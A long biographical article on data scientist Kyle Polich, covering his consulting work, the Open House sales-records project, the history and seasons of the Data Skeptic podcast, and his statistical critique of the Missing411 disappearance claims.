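# Kyle Polich: data scientist and host of the Data Skeptic podcast

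## Training and work as a data scientist

Kyle Polich is an American data scientist and consultant who has hosted Data Skeptic, a podcast on data science, machine learning and artificial intelligence, since 2014. He builds machine learning systems, which learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, for client companies. On the podcast, he interviews researchers about how such systems work and how far to trust them. The show is still running, and its November 16, 2026 episode, *Charts You Can Navigate by Ear*, is about making charts usable for blind and low-vision people. Although he earns his living from machine learning, Polich argues in public that people believe in it too easily. Most of what follows about his career comes from interviews in which he says a lot about methods but gives few names and dates.

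In *Data Skepticism with Kyle Polich*, a Software Engineering Daily interview released on May 31, 2017, Polich joked that "data science" has about as many definitions as there are YouTube videos on the question. His own definition emphasizes science. He says a data scientist works with data and follows the scientific method, which for him means above all testing ideas that could turn out to be false. Someone with a Ph.D. and several postdocs qualifies, and so does someone who stumbled into the field and is very good with Excel, as long as they go by the data rather than gut feeling and the data is right. He does expect some knowledge of statistics, and he named it when the interviewer, Sid Ramesh, pressed him for the one thing a beginner should learn first.

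The "Skeptic" in the podcast's name refers to scientific skepticism, which to Polich means holding beliefs only as strongly as the available evidence supports. He told Software Engineering Daily that this is "a very Bayesian idea". In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with some degree of belief in a claim and revises it as evidence comes in, with stronger evidence leading to larger revisions. Many people who call themselves skeptics mean something Polich rejects. By his definition, a "vaccine skeptic" is a denier, because the evidence that vaccines are safe and don't cause autism is overwhelming. He made the same point about climate change in May 2020 on Harpreet Sahota's podcast, The Artists of Data Science. There he also said his models were the magicians James Randi and Penn and Teller, who are known for debunking paranormal claims.

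Skepticism in this sense requires accepting well-supported claims as much as doubting poor ones. But people who reject vaccines usually think they are following the evidence too, and they can't tell from the definition alone where they have misjudged it. On vaccines, Polich relies on the scientific consensus, which is reasonable for anyone who can't check the studies personally but doesn't help with questions where no consensus exists yet.

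### From graduate school to consulting

Polich has a computer science degree. He did graduate work in artificial intelligence, focusing on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and affect one another's results. The best move for one program then depends on what the others will do, which is the kind of problem game theory studies. Polich told Software Engineering Daily that his research began to lead him into the game theory literature and that he found it hard to read. He could follow papers on the theory of computation, but for a long time he couldn't follow econometrics papers. He still thinks econometricians write equations badly, though he allowed that they may say the same about computer scientists.

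In the 2017 and 2020 interviews, Polich doesn't name a university, date his studies, or say whether he finished a graduate degree. He may be the Kyle Polich listed as co-author of a 2007 conference paper on the University of Illinois at Chicago's page for Piotr Gmytrasiewicz, a computer scientist there who works on rational agents. The field fits, but nothing on the page identifies this co-author as the podcaster. The paper, *Interactive dynamic influence diagrams* (Polich and Gmytrasiewicz, 2007), gives a fair idea of research in the area. It describes a way to represent the decisions of an agent that must plan around other agents. The agent keeps a set of models of what another agent might be like, with a degree of belief in each. It uses these models to predict what the other agent will do, then works out its own best response. One of the models may itself contain a model of the first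 agent, so the first agent can take into account what the other expects it to do.

Polich originally had a professorship in mind. What drew him away was a part-time job that he took to pay for graduate school, at a search-engine marketing company that helped small businesses use Google AdWords. This was ad tech, software for buying and targeting advertisements, and it suited someone with his training, since (as he told Sahota) artificial intelligence is largely statistics plus a lot of software design. In Teneva's *Interview with Kyle Polich, Data Skeptic Podcast Host*, he recalls slipping into data science "almost accidentally" because a company badly needed someone who understood both the software and the data. (The page carries a 2024 date, but Polich speaks there of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as a subject the show had yet to cover, so the conversation is probably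 some years older.)

Polich also traces his skepticism about data to the marketing job. The company had grown fast and had ended up with three or four versions of its data, which didn't all agree. He told The Artists of Data Science that this made him wonder what truth meant if the database was wrong. Better modeling wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the error was in the company's own records. The usual remedy is a single source of truth, one agreed store from which every report draws its numbers, and Polich hopes he helped the company get there.

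The job led Polich to move to California, and he was living in Los Angeles by 2017. According to The Artists of Data Science, by 2020 he had worked in ad tech, market research, e-commerce, video games, image recognition and satellite communication. He has also advised companies on whether to buy another firm's technology, sign a contract for it or build their own. In 2017 his main project was spam detection for a website. He said he could build on plenty of earlier work on spam, but the site's peculiarities took up his time. He described his work as end to end, from planning a solution on paper to building the system and then checking and monitoring it once it is running. He also said his experience did not extend to healthcare or financial technology.

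Polich went independent after a startup he worked for "imploded". He began hiring about a year later, and by May 2020 the company had about 12 people, depending on how one counts. He estimated that the same business would have needed 100 people fifteen years earlier, some of them just to run servers that his team could now rent in the cloud. The company, Data Skeptic, shares its name with the podcast, but most of its revenue came from consulting for small and medium-sized businesses, especially on machine learning with data that arrives continuously. It calls itself a boutique consulting firm and promises that Polich is personally involved in every project. That description names no clients, and Polich discusses past projects only in general terms, so outsiders have little basis for judging the results.

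In 2020 the team was developing a product that used probabilistic data structures, which save memory by allowing a small rate of error. Polich gave Sahota the example of the user agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser or automated crawler to a website. Any developer can invent a new one, so nobody has the full list. To check with certainty whether a string has appeared before, a program has to store every string it has received.

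A Bloom filter, the structure Polich recommends to beginners, avoids this. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each string, several hash functions (formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random number) each pick a position in the row, and the program writes a one there. To check a later string, the program looks at the positions picked for it. If any of them holds a zero, the string is new. If they all hold ones, the string has probably appeared before, though other strings may have filled those positions. A filter that gives a false match 1% of the time needs only about ten bits per string, however long the strings are. Polich said 99% accuracy is good enough for many business questions, and the saving lets a company count a great many things on cheap machines and feed the counts to a machine learning model.

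Polich also became a host of a second podcast, Software Engineering Daily, four years after he was interviewed on it. According to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of kyle polich*, the first episode he hosted came out on September 1, 2021. In it, he talked with Chris Riccomini and Dmitriy Ryaboy about how an engineer starts working on an existing software project. A business podcast still described him as the show's host in January 2023.

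### Open House

Most of Polich's client work is private, so a volunteer project gives the best view of how he builds things. Around the start of 2016, Polich and his wife were looking for a house. He wanted to treat the purchase as a data problem, using price trends down to the ZIP code and regressions (equations that estimate how a price varies with, say, floor area and location). He needed records of individual past sales, but commercial websites showed current listings, filtered as their operators chose. Sales records are public in the United States, with a few exceptions, but they were not easy to get in any one place.

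Open House was Polich's attempt to collect home sales records and give them away. Data Skeptic's *OpenHouse* (April 21, 2017), an episode with several of the project's volunteers, described the aim as centralizing and standardizing all publicly available sales records, for economists and sociologists as much as for home buyers.

The system had three main parts: a crawler that visited web pages and saved copies, parsers that extracted the useful fields from those copies, and an API through which other programs could add and retrieve records. The parsers took the most work, because each was a small program written for a particular page layout and would generally fail on another. Data Skeptic's *OpenHouse 2017 Goals* (2016) describes a plan to divide that work among volunteers. A volunteer would see a saved page both as a reader sees it and as raw code, write the parser in a window alongside,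 and test it immediately. The system would then put the finished parser into service automatically. Polich wanted tasks that a person could finish in four hours, since many people like the idea of contributing to open-source software but very few can give it ten hours a week.

The same document's targets for 2017 included at least 100 million distinct US listings, half of all sales that year, and a start in three other countries. By the end of May, Polich was describing the project as somewhere between an alpha and a beta release. Coverage was good in Los Angeles and parts of Pennsylvania but sparse elsewhere.

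The API's results also needed careful handling. According to Data Skeptic's *How OpenHouse Selects Which Listings to Show*, the team had cut corners on sampling to gather as much data as it could. A user who asked for a limited number of listings got them in order of upload. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that the database held 10,000 sales for a county, and that a volunteer had uploaded the first 2,000, all from 2009, when prices were low. A request for 500 listings would return only 2009 sales, and their average would be a poor guide to current prices there. The team advised users to download every record for the area and remove the duplicates before starting the analysis.

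The planned fix was to return listings in random order, but then two people who sent the same request would get different results and couldn't check each other's work. The team meant to solve this with a shared random seed, a number that determines the random order. They would change the seed every hour or every day, so identical requests would return the same results until the next change. It is unclear what happened to Open House after May 2017.

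### Deciding what data is worth

Open House cost its volunteers time. In a business, better data costs money, and Polich's rule for deciding whether to spend it comes from decision theory. He gave it to Software Engineering Daily as the value-of-information equation:

*value of information = expected result with the information − expected result without it − cost of the information*

"Expected" here means the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Polich's example was deciding whether to pay for an inspection of a used car. He gave no figures, so those here are illustrative. The car costs $8,000. It is worth $10,000 if it is sound and $4,000 if it has a hidden fault, which has a 25% chance. An inspection costs $150 and is always accurate.

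A buyer who skips the inspection gains $2,000 three times out of four and loses $4,000 the other time. The average gain is $500 ($1,500 minus $1,000), so buying without an inspection is still better than not buying. A buyer who pays for the inspection buys only if the car is sound, gaining $2,000 three times out of four and nothing otherwise, an average of $1,500 before the fee. The inspection therefore adds $1,000 on average, or $850 after the fee.

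The inspection helps only when it changes the buyer's mind. If a faulty car were still worth $8,500, the buyer would take it either way, and the same flawless report would waste $150. The inspection's value also depends on its accuracy. If it caught only half the faults, the average result before the fee would fall to $1,000, and the inspection would be worth $350.

Companies face the same calculation with larger numbers. Polich's example was an online store whose customers open second accounts. The store can link some of these accounts through cookies, small files that websites leave in a browser, but it will never link them all correctly because people also switch between devices. If better tracking costs half a million dollars, somebody has to show that the improved data would lead to decisions worth at least that much. Some data isn't worth buying at any price, such as a century of lottery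 results, which would be a large and tidy dataset but would almost certainly not help anyone predict the next draw. Polich thinks the difference between senior and junior data scientists may be that senior ones ask how predictable something could possibly be before they build anything.

The arithmetic is easy once the inputs are known, and a mechanic could estimate them reasonably well for a used car. The inputs are much less certain for the half-million-dollar tracking system, because the company has to estimate how often data it doesn't yet have would change its decisions and how much those changes would help. The people making these estimates will often be the ones who want the new system.

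## The Data Skeptic podcast from 2014 to 2026

Polich started a podcast partly because of a takeover that nearly went through before anyone had examined the startup's technology. Companies sometimes asked him whether to buy a startup, and he described this "especially egregious case" to Software Engineering Daily. The startup had given a polished demo, and investors and finance people were already involved in the deal by the time Polich and his colleagues looked at the product itself. They found "literally nothing there" behind the demo. They worked out how the product got its results and rebuilt it in about ten lines of code. The product didn't do what the startup had described, and the deal collapsed.

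Polich thought it had got so far because the buyers were smart business people who didn't understand the technical side, while the sellers were good at marketing and kept mentioning machine learning and AI. He left out the company, the product and the date to avoid legal trouble, so nobody can check the story. The ten lines of code are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Polich said in the same interview that companies could rent good facial recognition for fractions of a penny, and a program that calls such a service can be very short. The more serious problem was that the product's real use wasn't the advertised one.

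Polich thought the buyers had made a common mistake in assuming that a result must be right because somebody used data science or a known forecasting package. A good method still fails if the programming is faulty or the data is bad. He wanted a show that taught the field and encouraged people to question what they didn't understand.

Polich had liked audio since childhood, when he collected recordings of old radio programs from "Those Were the Days", a show on Chicago's WBBM AM. He also burned discs for an MP3 CD player long before podcasts existed. He told Teneva that combining data science with scientific skepticism felt natural, and that the show gave him an excuse to keep up with the academic literature on behalf of people who couldn't. Pod Engine's directory entry for *Data Skeptic* dates the first release to May 23, 2014.

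### Interviews and mini episodes

In its early years, the show alternated between long episodes and mini episodes. In the long ones, Polich interviewed researchers and practitioners, which was the part he enjoyed most. In the mini episodes, he explained one concept to his co-host and wife, Linh Da Tran, who is not a data scientist. Sid Ramesh, who interviewed him for Software Engineering Daily, thought the couple sounded like a professor and a student. Polich wanted listeners to know what the concept was for and where it could go wrong, but he didn't expect them to be able to build anything afterward.

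Some mini episodes prepared listeners for the next interview. Data Skeptic's *[MINI] Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), a ten-minute episode released on May 5, explained generative adversarial networks (GANs), a way of training two neural networks against each other. In its example, one network, the discriminator, learns to recognize photos of birds, while the other, the generator, learns to produce fakes that the discriminator accepts as real. Each network's improvement makes the other's task harder, so with training the fakes improve and the discriminator gets better at borderline cases.

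A week later, Polich interviewed Arnab Ghosh and Viveka Kulharia about a weakness of GANs called mode collapse, in which the generator's samples have very little variety. If one picture of a sparrow reliably fools the discriminator, the generator may keep making sparrows. Ghosh and Kulharia used several generators and proposed two remedies, both of which would have been hard to follow for a listener who had never heard of a discriminator. One adds a term to the generators' objective that compares their samples and enforces diversity. The other changes the discriminator's objective to push each generator toward a different, identifiable kind of output.

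Polich said he usually chose mini episode topics on a whim, sometimes on the afternoon of the recording, but the show's 2017 episode list looks more like a course. After a primer on deep learning in February, the mini episodes covered the perceptron (a single artificial neuron) in March, then networks of neurons, and in April backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to correct a network's errors. An episode in late June covered the vanishing gradient, a problem in which the correction signal fades before it reaches a network's early layers, and one in September covered long short-term memory, a network design that reduces this problem.

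Other episodes tested a claim. In one, Polich and Karen Blakemore asked whether appearing on Saturday Night Live makes a band more popular, using visits to the band's Wikipedia page as the measure. Comparing visits before and after the show would be misleading, because a rising band gains readers anyway. They instead used CausalImpact, a statistical package based on work by Google researchers. It estimates how many visits the page would have had without the appearance, based on similar series that usually move with it. The measured effect is the difference between the actual visits and that estimate.

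They found little sign of a boost. Polich acknowledged that there might still be one that was too small to detect because the bands were already so popular, and that Wikipedia visits are an imperfect measure of popularity. Episode 64, a lighter one, was an attempt to calculate the probability that Bigfoot exists.

### The move to seasons

In 2017, after an informal series on deep learning earlier that year, Polich began spending several months of the podcast at a time on one theme. He explained the change in Data Skeptic's *Computational Complexity Theory for Data Scientists* (2017). The first formal theme was computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Polich conceded that it might seem to have little to do with data science or skepticism.

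He justified it by saying that cheap cloud computing leads people to think they can solve any problem by adding machines. In November, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gave a counterexample on the show, the problem of determining whether Facebook has 100 users who are all friends with one another. Even with all of Facebook's data, checking every group of 100 would take more steps than any computer could perform. A data scientist who recognizes this kind of problem can suggest a slightly different one that is easier to solve, or look for an approximate answer.

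Data Skeptic lists its seasons from 2018 onward by year. Most of the months below come from episode listings, including those in the podm8 and Play Podcasts directories.

| Season | Began | Some of what it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Computational complexity | October 2017 | The limits of efficient computation |
| Artificial intelligence | December 2017 | Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* |
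| Fake news | July 2018 | Automated fact-checking at the UK's Full Fact |
| Natural language processing | January 2019 | Searching computer code by meaning |
| Interpretability; consensus | 2020 | How models reach decisions; how people and machines agree |
| Time series | 2021 | Forecasting from past patterns |
| k-means clustering; physically distributed systems; ad tech | 2022 | Grouping unlabeled data; remote work; ad auctions |
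| Surveys; machine intelligence | 2023 | Bots in online survey panels; the limits of AI models |
| Animal intelligence | January 2024 | Ape gestures, octopus learning, ant colonies |
| Graphs and networks | October 2024 | Fraud, power grids, criminal organizations |
| Recommender systems | August 2025 | Fairness, fake reviews, user control |
| Human-computer interaction | September 2026 | Augmented reality, accessible charts |

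The show's own list dates the animal intelligence season to 2023, but Data Skeptic (2024) introduced it on January 29, 2024. Polich told Teneva that he picked two themes a year, with about 25 episodes each, and that he never struggled to find material because he had months to spend on a subject. Later seasons didn't follow that plan. The one on recommender systems ran for more than a year.

The mini episodes disappeared gradually. In 2017, one on Turing machines came a week before an interview about the complexity of machine learning, and Tran was still taking part when the language season opened in January 2019. The co-hosts of the two 2024 seasons had a different role because they knew more about the subject than Polich did. Becky Hansis-O'Neill, who co-hosted the animal season, studied learning in bumblebees and tarantulas as a Ph.D. student at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. In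 one episode listed in Winamp's *Data Skeptic*, she and Polich discussed a classic paper on how chess players remember positions. Grandmasters recall boards with familiar groups of pieces much better than beginners do, partly through chunking, which means remembering each group as a single unit. They lose most of that advantage when the board has no familiar groups.

Data Skeptic's *Network Analysis in Practice* opened the next season on October 14, 2024, with Asaf Shapira, a network analysis consultant who hosts his own podcast, NETfrix. Polich was now often the one asking for explanations. In Data Skeptic's *Networks and Recommender Systems* (August 2025), for example, Shapira described a basic way to recommend products. It starts with a network that links customers to the products they have bought, then removes the customers and links any two products that had a buyer in common. If many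 people bought both a watch and a necklace, the link between them is a reasonable basis for a recommendation. But Shapira might also buy a watch and some cucumbers on the same shopping trip, and the method would link those too, so a system has to separate such coincidences from real patterns.

### Finding guests

Most guests are researchers, and the show finds them by searching arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Data Skeptic advises people who want to be interviewed to publish good research there: "We crawl it. We'll find you." It doesn't work with PR agencies and says it can't respond to the unsolicited pitches it gets every day.

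One result was a March 2025 episode with Justin Wang Ngai Yeung, then a Ph.D. candidate at Northeastern University in London. According to the Network Science Institute's *New episode "Criminal Networks" on the "Data Skeptic" podcast* (2025), the conversation was based on a preprint he co-wrote about how poor data affects police efforts to disrupt criminal networks. A publicist would have been unlikely to pitch it. In Data Skeptic's *Network of Past Guests Collaborations*, from the same season, Polich and Shapira discussed a project that linked the show's former guests by the papers they had written together.

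Searching for papers is a sensible defense against the kind of salesmanship Polich saw in the failed acquisition, since each guest must have written something others can read and criticize. But it doesn't show that the work is right, and it misses people who don't publish. Missing them was a problem for the recommender season because, as Shapira pointed out, much of the best work happens inside companies. Polich therefore invited practitioners to write in, but only those "getting their hands dirty", not chief executives or other top managers. Later guests included a machine learning engineer at Walmart and a content curator in streaming television.

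The show hasn't always been so strict. In December 2023, Amir Netz, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Fabric, came on to discuss how companies could use Microsoft's data analysis tools. Listeners had good reason to treat that episode more as a product presentation than as an interview about a paper.

### Episodes and audience

Apple Podcasts listed 555 episodes of *Data Skeptic* in late 2024. In June 2026, Rephonic listed 601 and Pod Engine listed 614. Directories may count corrected uploads differently, and the show has re-released at least one episode in a "fixed" version.

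Podm8's listing suggests that Data Skeptic had released about 230 episodes by August 2018, about 221 weeks after its first release. That month, the podcast Data Journeys introduced Polich as the host of nearly 400 episodes, according to the description on ivy.fm, which is much too high. If there had been 400 by then, the show would have released only about 155 in the next six years, or roughly 25 a year, but it released more than that in the first ten months of 2024 alone.

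Libsyn, which hosts the show's audio files, has an undated page for advertisers that lists 16,500 downloads per episode of *Data Skeptic*. Downloads aren't the same as listeners, since podcast apps can download episodes that nobody plays. According to the page, 87% of the audience are men, 57% have a master's degree or a doctorate, and about half live in the United States.

Data Skeptic itself claims "tens of millions of downloads". At 16,500 downloads each, 600 episodes would total 9.9 million, and reaching 20 million would take an average of about 33,000. The per-episode figure and the claimed total could both be true, because advertising figures often count only the first weeks after release, while people keep downloading old episodes for years, and the audience may once have been larger. Neither page explains its method. The show earns money from sponsors, whose advertisements Polich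 reads himself, and in January 2025 Data Skeptic (2025) offered an ad-free version for $5 a month.

Data Skeptic still describes the podcast as weekly. In August 2025, Polich apologized for a gap in episodes, which he blamed on being swamped with work. He had hired an editor, a production coordinator and a director of technology, and he promised to return to a weekly schedule. That schedule didn't last. Libsyn lists 17 episodes from January 26 to October 5, 2026, about one every 16 days, with none between May 1 and June 17. In November, new episodes came out on consecutive Mondays, the 9th and the 16th.

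### Depth and explanation

The main advantage of a season is that listeners can compare several people's ideas about the same problem, which would be hard if the show changed its subject every week. In early 2026, for example, David Liu of Cornell University explained how a standard recommendation technique can concentrate on popular items and fail people with unusual tastes. He argued that giving some data more weight could improve both fairness and performance. Three weeks later, Anas Buhayh discussed a simulation in which users could choose between a mainstream algorithm and a niche one. The niche algorithms served people with unusual tastes better, but might also leave them seeing only one kind of thing. In March, Ervin Dervishaj described a method that made recommendations easier to interpret but did not consistently improve them.

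The change probably made the show less helpful to beginners. In 2017 they heard a ten-minute explanation of GANs a week before the interview that required it. One listener, in a review on Rephonic, singled out the mini episodes as "a great way to learn the basics". In the recommender season, guests explained terms as they went, but Polich's own overview came at the end. *Recommender Systems Origin Story* covered the field's history and basic methods in August 2026, a year after the season began. The season could easily have opened with a short version of that episode.

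The show also does less of its own checking. The Saturday Night Live episode took a claim people might believe and looked for data that could disprove it. In an interview about a new paper, the guest explains a result they usually have a stake in. Polich can ask about weak points, but he can't rerun the study during a half-hour conversation.

Some guests do test popular beliefs. Hannes Rosenbusch, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in March 2026 that Goodreads stars are a poor measure of a book's quality, because for many professionally published books the ratings depend more on differences between readers than on differences between books. But such episodes now depend on a researcher having already done the testing. For years, the show's description included a promise to use critical thinking and the scientific method "to evaluate the veracity of claims". By October 2026,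 the description on Libsyn had replaced that line with a promise of expert interviews, explainer episodes and a broad survey of how technology is changing the world.

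## The Missing411 investigation and the skeptic community

In early 2016, Polich began investigating a popular claim that people disappear from US national parks in ways that ordinary accidents can't explain. The writer David Paulides, a former California police officer, calls these cases Missing411, probably after the number Americans dial for telephone information. By mid-2017 there were more than 1,440 cases, according to Polich's article "An Investigation of the Missing411 Conspiracy" in the skeptics' magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* (July/August 2017).

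Paulides considers the circumstances unusual and accuses the National Park Service of obstructing attempts to investigate, but he doesn't propose a cause. By his account, the work began when a park ranger told him that senior law enforcement staff were worried about the disappearances and that the service was trying to limit publicity. ExplorersWeb's *Exploration Mysteries* lists features he treats as typical, including search dogs that find no scent, missing clothes, bad weather, nearby water, and bodies found in places already searched. He also sees geographical clusters, for example around Yosemite.

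Polich listened to a lot of paranormal podcasts, and the word "clusters" caught his attention because it is also a term in data analysis. Paulides had previously written about Bigfoot, but Polich argued that skeptics should judge Missing411 separately, just as they accept Linus Pauling's chemistry even though he was wrong about vitamin C.

### Checking the cases

Polich first presented his findings on January 7, 2017, at a SkeptiCamp, an inexpensive one-day conference with mostly local speakers. Monterey County Skeptics, a California group that promotes science and critical thinking, hosted the event. The group's co-founder Susan Gerbic (2017), in *Local Skeptical Outreach & Activism*, called Polich's talk the day's most surprising and asked him to write it up. He posted a short account on the Data Skeptic site in February, and the magazine article followed that summer.

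Polich found that the disappearances were real and that Paulides had generally reported them accurately, but he saw nothing mysterious in them. Dunning (2021) reports in *Why You Needn't Worry About the Missing 411*, an episode of the debunking podcast Skeptoid, that Polich checked a sample of the cases. Neither Dunning nor Polich's post gives the size of the sample or explains how Polich chose it, and both affect how much the check can show. For example, if he had picked 50 cases at random and all of them had held up, as many as 6% of the collection, or about 86 of 1,440 cases, could still plausibly be wrong.

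An accurate report can also mislead by leaving something out, and some critics accuse Paulides of doing that. The failed search for Stacy Arras would seem much stranger if a report left out the dry, dusty conditions. Arras, who was 14, vanished in Yosemite in 1981 after walking off to photograph a lake, and search dogs found no trace of her. Vice reported in October 2017 that, according to investigators at the time, the conditions might have made it harder for the dogs to pick up a scent.

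### Dogs, clothes and coincidences

Polich said he was no expert on tracking dogs but saw no reason to expect them to succeed every time. He also pointed out a selection effect, a pattern produced by how cases were chosen rather than by what happened in them. If dogs pick up a scent, it should lead searchers to the missing person, alive or dead, which makes the case less likely to become a mystery. The figures in this table are made up, but they show how large the effect can be.

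| Result of the dog search | Searches | Unsolved | Share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scent found | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| No scent found | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

The dogs fail in only 20% of these searches, but those failures account for 71% of the unsolved cases (100 of 140). Someone who read only about the unsolved cases would think that dogs usually fail.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Missing411 includes people whom searchers eventually found. But Paulides also treats a failed dog search as a sign of a Missing411 case. If he selects cases partly by that sign, his collection will contain many failed dog searches no matter what happened to the people.

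Paulides also finds it strange that people remove clothes in the cold. A member of Polich's SkeptiCamp audience told him about a likely reason, called paradoxical undressing. In the cold, the body narrows the blood vessels near the skin to save heat. The usual explanation is that this narrowing fails in the last stages of hypothermia, so warm blood returns to the skin and the person feels hot. Polich thought this explained the undressing quite well. It wouldn't explain missing clothes in warm weather, so an investigator would still need to check the conditions in each case. Dunning says search-and-rescue workers know the behavior well, so Polich could probably have learned about it earlier by asking one.

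Some of Paulides's other patterns are much weaker. Gerbic recalled that in the talk, Paulides connected two women who went missing in different years because their names, Amy and Ann, both had three letters and began with A. Nobody had predicted that such names would matter. The 1,440 cases form about a million pairs, so if one pair in 10,000 shared some striking but meaningless detail, a patient reader would still find about 100.

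Paulides has also written that the connection between some disappearances and berries "cannot be denied". There may well be a connection, but it needn't be mysterious, since people picking berries leave the trail and look at the bushes instead of where they are going.

### The missing baseline

Polich's most important objection was that Paulides had not argued that more people go missing than would be expected if nothing unusual were happening. Some people will always go missing in wild country, so Paulides would need to know that expected number before a long list of cases could be evidence of anything unusual. Dunning went further and wrote that none of the books claims that people disappear at an unexpected rate.

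Polich's February 2017 post doesn't calculate an expected rate either. It shows that Paulides hasn't demonstrated an excess of disappearances, but not that there isn't one. Polich's overall conclusion went further. He said that no case stood out to him and that the frequencies didn't seem outside expectations. Testing the claim about frequencies would require comparing the expected number of disappearances with the actual number, and nobody has a reliable count because the Park Service doesn't keep track of missing people.

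The available figures also count different things. National Parks Traveler (2018) reported at least 60 unresolved cases in the national park system. The figure of 1,600 often cited in discussions of Missing411 covers all public land, about 28% of the United States. The journalist Jon Billman, who gives the same figure in a book on wilderness disappearances, calls it a "rounded guesstimation" and thinks it is far too low, according to Strange Outdoors. Paulides's total includes people who were later found.

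Dunning thought it should be possible to calculate a rate because most parks count their visitors, but he didn't attempt it. Visitor counts would give only a crude rate, because someone who drives through a park in an afternoon and a hiker who spends a week alone in its backcountry can each count as one visit, although the hiker is much more likely to disappear.

With better data, the test would be simple. Suppose a park should have four unresolved disappearances over 30 years, given its terrain and visitors. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce five or more about 37% of the time, so five would be unremarkable. It would produce 12 or more less than 0.1% of the time, so 12 would deserve an investigation.

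Searching for clusters across the whole country requires a stricter standard. If each of the 63 US national parks had an expected count of four disappearances, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one park had nine or more by luck. A map would then show an apparent hot spot with more than twice the expected number.

### The case against the Park Service

Paulides has better grounds for complaining about the Park Service's records. He used the Freedom of Information Act to request lists of missing people, and he says the service first replied that it had none. He says that when he asked it to compile them, its attorney quoted him $34,000 for Yosemite and $1.4 million for the whole park system. According to Dunning, Polich confirmed that Paulides had made the requests he described and that the service had denied at least some of them.

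Dunning's explanation is that the Park Service didn't have the information. In 2021, it had fewer than 2,000 law enforcement rangers, and local police and sheriffs handled many cases. A national police network holds reports that become criminal investigations, but users have to search it by details such as a person's name, so it can't list everyone who went missing in a particular park. The Interior Department also had its own $15 million incident database, but it tended to create duplicate entries, Vice reported, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service refused to use it.

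In Polich's summary, Paulides accuses the Park Service of either hiding the data or at least being negligent in its monitoring. Vice's and Dunning's accounts support the charge of negligence fairly well, although some of the blame may belong to whoever sets the service's budget. The accounts don't show that anyone hid anything. Polich asked in his post whether there was evidence of "a formal conspiracy" and answered that nobody had presented any. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of hiding data, but it doesn't address the more plausible charge of negligence.

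Polich also wrote that he might change his mind if he saw a specific claim about how often people go missing and evidence of a conspiracy inside the Park Service. Half-jokingly, he added that nobody had yet come back with a wild tale of alien abduction or "transdimensional bigfoot". That was a little hasty, because Missing411 does contain some similar stories. In 1950, two-year-old Jackie Copeland vanished from a picnic and turned up in a swamp the next morning. He said he had followed a creature that was peering at him from behind a tree. This is very weak evidence, since a toddler could easily have seen an ordinary animal or imagined one.

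Polich was first interested in Missing411 because he considered it a formal claim he could investigate analytically. By the time of the magazine article, he was calling it a "vague claim" that something unusual was happening. The second description seems more accurate, because the theory doesn't specify a cause or a rate, so no data could disprove it. Polich could still check individual cases and offer ordinary explanations for particular details.

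### Replies and later use

The talk did not persuade Paulides's supporters. A year later, Gerbic (2018), in *MCS SkeptiCamp*, counted 75 comments on the video, almost all negative, and 51 thumbs-down votes. She was pleased because the critics had at least discovered the group.

The Observer Magazine's *Where the Wild Things Are* gives a more considered defense of Paulides. It argues that researchers often study only a subset of cases, that Paulides has no duty to solve the mystery, and that accurate accounts of disappearances help search-and-rescue officials. These are fair points, and a doctor might reasonably collect reports of patients with the same rare symptom. But to show that the symptom was linked to a drug, the doctor would also need to know how many people without the symptom took the drug. Paulides would similarly have to compare his cases with ordinary disappearances.

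According to the same defense, Paulides has at different times ruled out parental negligence, animal attacks and human involvement, which also weakens the idea that he is only asking questions. Ruling out an animal attack requires showing that it didn't happen, which is difficult without a body.

Polich's work reached more people through Wikipedia than through the video. After the 2017 talk, Gerbic asked volunteers from Guerrilla Skepticism on Wikipedia, a project she founded, to work on the Paulides article. One of them, Rob Palmer, removed poor citations and promotional language, and the article came to include Polich's research. By early 2018, the rewritten article had about 126,000 page views, while the video had about 2,300.

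In 2021, Dunning relied on Polich for the accuracy of the cases and for the records requests. Dunning also used a student paper by Madilyn Oster, who examined 243 cases to test Paulides's claims about who goes missing. Paulides had said that missing people tend to be particularly young or old. Dunning considered this disproved because 132 of Oster's cases (54%) were people aged 20 to 59.

Oster's comparison also lacks a baseline. If 75% of the people who hike in remote areas were aged 20 to 59, the remaining 25% would account for 46% of the disappearances, and Paulides would be right that the young and old go missing unusually often. Oster's figures show that middle-aged people make up a large share of the cases, but they can't show whether the young and old are overrepresented without the ages of everyone else who was there.

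Skeptoid and Wikipedia repeat Polich's finding that the cases are real, but both got it from him, so they don't independently confirm it. Published results from someone else's random sample of cases would add more than another summary of Polich's work.

### Ties to organized skepticism

Polich was part of the skeptic community before he investigated Missing411. He spoke about statistics at the first Monterey County SkeptiCamp, and by 2018 he had spoken at all four. In *Crypto*, a Data Skeptic episode released on July 17, 2015, he asked earlier guests and other experts to help estimate the probability that Bigfoot exists. The episode was light-hearted, but it raised a serious question about how to update a very small probability as evidence comes in.

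Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that someone starts by giving Bigfoot a one-in-a-million chance of existing, then hears ten reports, each twice as likely if Bigfoot is real as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance to about one in 1,000. But suppose also that, if Bigfoot existed, there would be a 99% chance that somebody would have found a body by now. The lack of one would then lower the chance to about one in 100,000. The calculation depends heavily on the reports being independent. Ten people who had all just seen the same Bigfoot film would provide much less evidence than ten who had never heard of it.

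Polich was also a guest on other skeptics' podcasts. The Skeptic Zone, an Australian show, interviewed him in June 2018 about being skeptical of data. He appeared on it again in November 2022, when Rob Palmer, the volunteer who had rewritten the article on Paulides, reported from CSICon, the conference of the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, the organization behind *Skeptical Inquirer*. The conference was held in Las Vegas from October 20 to 23, according to its program (CSICon, 2022). Palmer ran into Polich in the halls, according to ivy.fm's description of the episode.

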